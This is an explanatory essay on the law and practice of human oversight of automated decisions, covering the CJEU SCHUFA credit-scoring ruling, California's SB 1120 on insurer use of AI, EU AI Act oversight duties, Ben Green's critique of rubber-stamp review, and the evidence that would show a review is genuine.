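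A bank might try to stay outside Article 22 by having a clerk sign every refusal. The CJEU considered a similar division of work in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and, in broad terms, how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

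The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the woman a full explanation, because SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's account that lenders refuse applicants with low scores in almost all cases. The legal status of a score can therefore depend on how people use it. Suppose two banks buy the same score. Clerks at the first refuse 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, while clerks at the second check payslips and lend to 300 of 1,000 such applicants. The ruling fits the first bank much better than the second, but the court didn't set a percentage at which a score counts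 as the decision.

A bank could reduce its clerks' rate of agreement by telling them to reverse a few refusals, whether or not those refusals were wrong. Its decisions would then look less automated without being any better.

### A doctor's name and phone number

California's law, also known as the "Physicians Make Decisions Act" (Petrie-Flom Center, *AI in Medicine*, 2024), is more specific about who must decide and what they must consider. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

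A health insurer can still use a model to collect records, sort requests and draft a recommendation, but every refusal must go through a clinician. It is less clear whether the model may approve care alone. The ban lists only denying, delaying and modifying care, which suggests that the model may approve it, but the law's next sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity for a clinician.

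When an insurer refuses a request, its letter to the treating doctor must name the professional responsible and give a direct phone number. The doctor can then call to supply a fact missing from the file, a step the insurer might not have designed itself. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), the California Department of Insurance reminds insurers that they must also review the tool's performance periodically and open the tool to inspection.

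### Seventy-two seconds per patient

Suppose a health insurer's model recommends 400 refusals a day, and one doctor reviews them all in eight hours, which gives her 72 seconds for each. She is licensed and competent, her name is on the letters, and she is free to disagree. But she can hardly read a medical history in that time, so she reads the model's summary and signs. If she took ten minutes per patient, the insurer would need more than eight doctors.

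SB 1120 gives the insurer five business days to decide ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones, but it sets no minimum time for the doctor's review. A regulator could argue that nobody can review and consider a patient's history in 72 seconds. To prove it, the regulator would need records of how long the doctor spent and which documents she opened.

A bank could meet much of Article 14's wording in a similar way, by sending its overseers on a course about automation bias and giving them a stop button, then judging them by how many files they close. The "necessary support" in Article 26 could include time, but the text doesn't say so. Article 14 does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", but unlike Utah's terms for the acne pilot, it sets no figure that would show whether they do.

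### How a reviewer can make a bad system acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that these policies can be worse than ineffective. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, but an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen stress that officials remain free to disagree with the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

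Green concludes from the research that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies expect, because they follow wrong advice and override good advice. He argues that, if so, requiring a person to oversee a faulty algorithm makes it seem safe enough to use without making it safe. Officials and the public then stop asking whether the agency should use it at all.

Green's main example is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges to use it with discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show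 it to judges if it may not change any.

Green's first step is too strong as a general rule. The bail judges who mostly overrode an algorithm badly support it, but the child-welfare workers who caught many faulty scores don't, and Green himself cites them as an exception. He also leaves open whether better design could improve oversight. His second step can rest on the weaker assumption that an agency has never tested its reviewers. Such an agency doesn't know whether they make the system safer, so it can't use their presence as a reason to trust the system.

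Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to explain in writing why it suits the decision, and give evidence that it improves people's decisions and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could start only after approval. If the algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, the agency shouldn't use it even with a person in charge.

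Green's proposal would have required the health insurer in the example to test its doctor at 72 seconds per case before relying on her. The drawbacks are that the agency would have to repeat the tests for each new version of the model, and a slow approval could keep a useful tool from people who are getting worse decisions without it. Green designed the proposal for governments. A private insurer has no equivalent of public approval, though a regulator could ask it for the same evidence.

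### The nearest person takes the blame

A reviewer who can't prevent mistakes may still be blamed for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person has limited control over the technology but protects it by taking the blame.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room didn't display the water level directly, and a reading from another tank misled the operators into shutting off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse. But other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

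Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

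These cases show how blame can shift, but not how often it does. The three laws place most duties on organisations rather than on the reviewer. The AI Act places them on providers and deployers, the GDPR places them on the company that controls the data, and California can fine the health insurer for each failure. These laws don't stop an employer from disciplining the doctor who signed 400 refusals a day. Liability law, which differs between countries, determines whether a patient can claim compensation and from whom.

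### Reasons to require a person anyway

Even when a person decides badly, the customer may still be able to talk to them. In California, the treating doctor can phone the clinician who refused the treatment, and a borrower who contests an automated refusal can explain that the debt on her file belongs to someone else. Such an appeal brings in information that neither the model nor the first reviewer had.

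Green criticizes appeals for putting the work on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know how to appeal. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and five of those 50 people appeal. Even a perfect appeals officer would correct only those five. Appeals are valuable to the people who use them, but they can't replace checks on the other cases.

Involving a person may also be worthwhile even when the model is more accurate. One reason is that the model may lack information. A supporter of SB 1120, quoted by the California State Senate, said that an algorithm "does not fully know and understand a patient's medical history". This argument gets weaker as models receive fuller records. Green cites an argument from the philosopher Reuben Binns that doesn't depend on accuracy. Binns argues that treating people as individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves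 ethics and context. Green also cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision.

Suppose a model is right in 92% of cases and people are right in 89%. Requiring a person to decide then leads to three more mistakes per 100 decisions. Many people might accept that for a prison sentence, partly because they want someone to weigh the defendant's circumstances and answer for the result, but few would accept it for reading the date on an invoice. This reason for requiring a person only holds if the person really considers the case. A doctor who signs after 72 seconds adds expense without exercising individual judgement.

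### Evidence that a review is real

To show that a review is more than a signature, a designer needs evidence of five things. Green's "meaningful" policies, Article 26 and SB 1120 each cover some of them, but none covers all five in a measurable form.

| What the reviewer needs | Evidence | How it can exist only on paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Her decision stands, and disagreeing doesn't hurt her pay or appraisal | Every disagreement needs a manager's signature |
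| Time | Logged minutes per case, compared with how long a careful review takes | A daily quota sets the pace |
| Information | She opens the original records and can ask for more | She sees only the model's summary |
| Competence | Her results on cases with known answers | A certificate from a training course |
| A record of changed decisions | What the model recommended, what she decided, why, and whether she was right | A count of overrides |

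Filling in the last row also requires checking the decisions she didn't change. Suppose the doctor reviews 2,000 recommended refusals and reverses 40, and independent clinicians find that 36 of those reversals were right. They also recheck a random 200 of the 1,960 refusals she upheld and find that 10 were wrong. That suggests about 98 wrong refusals among all 1,960, so she caught 36 of about 134, or 27%. Because they rechecked only 200, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 43%.

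The insurer should keep these records for as long as patients can complain, which may be longer than the AI Act's minimum of six months for logs. The records should also include how many cases the doctor had that day and what her screen showed. If the 300th refusal of a shift harms a patient, an investigator can then see who set the workload.
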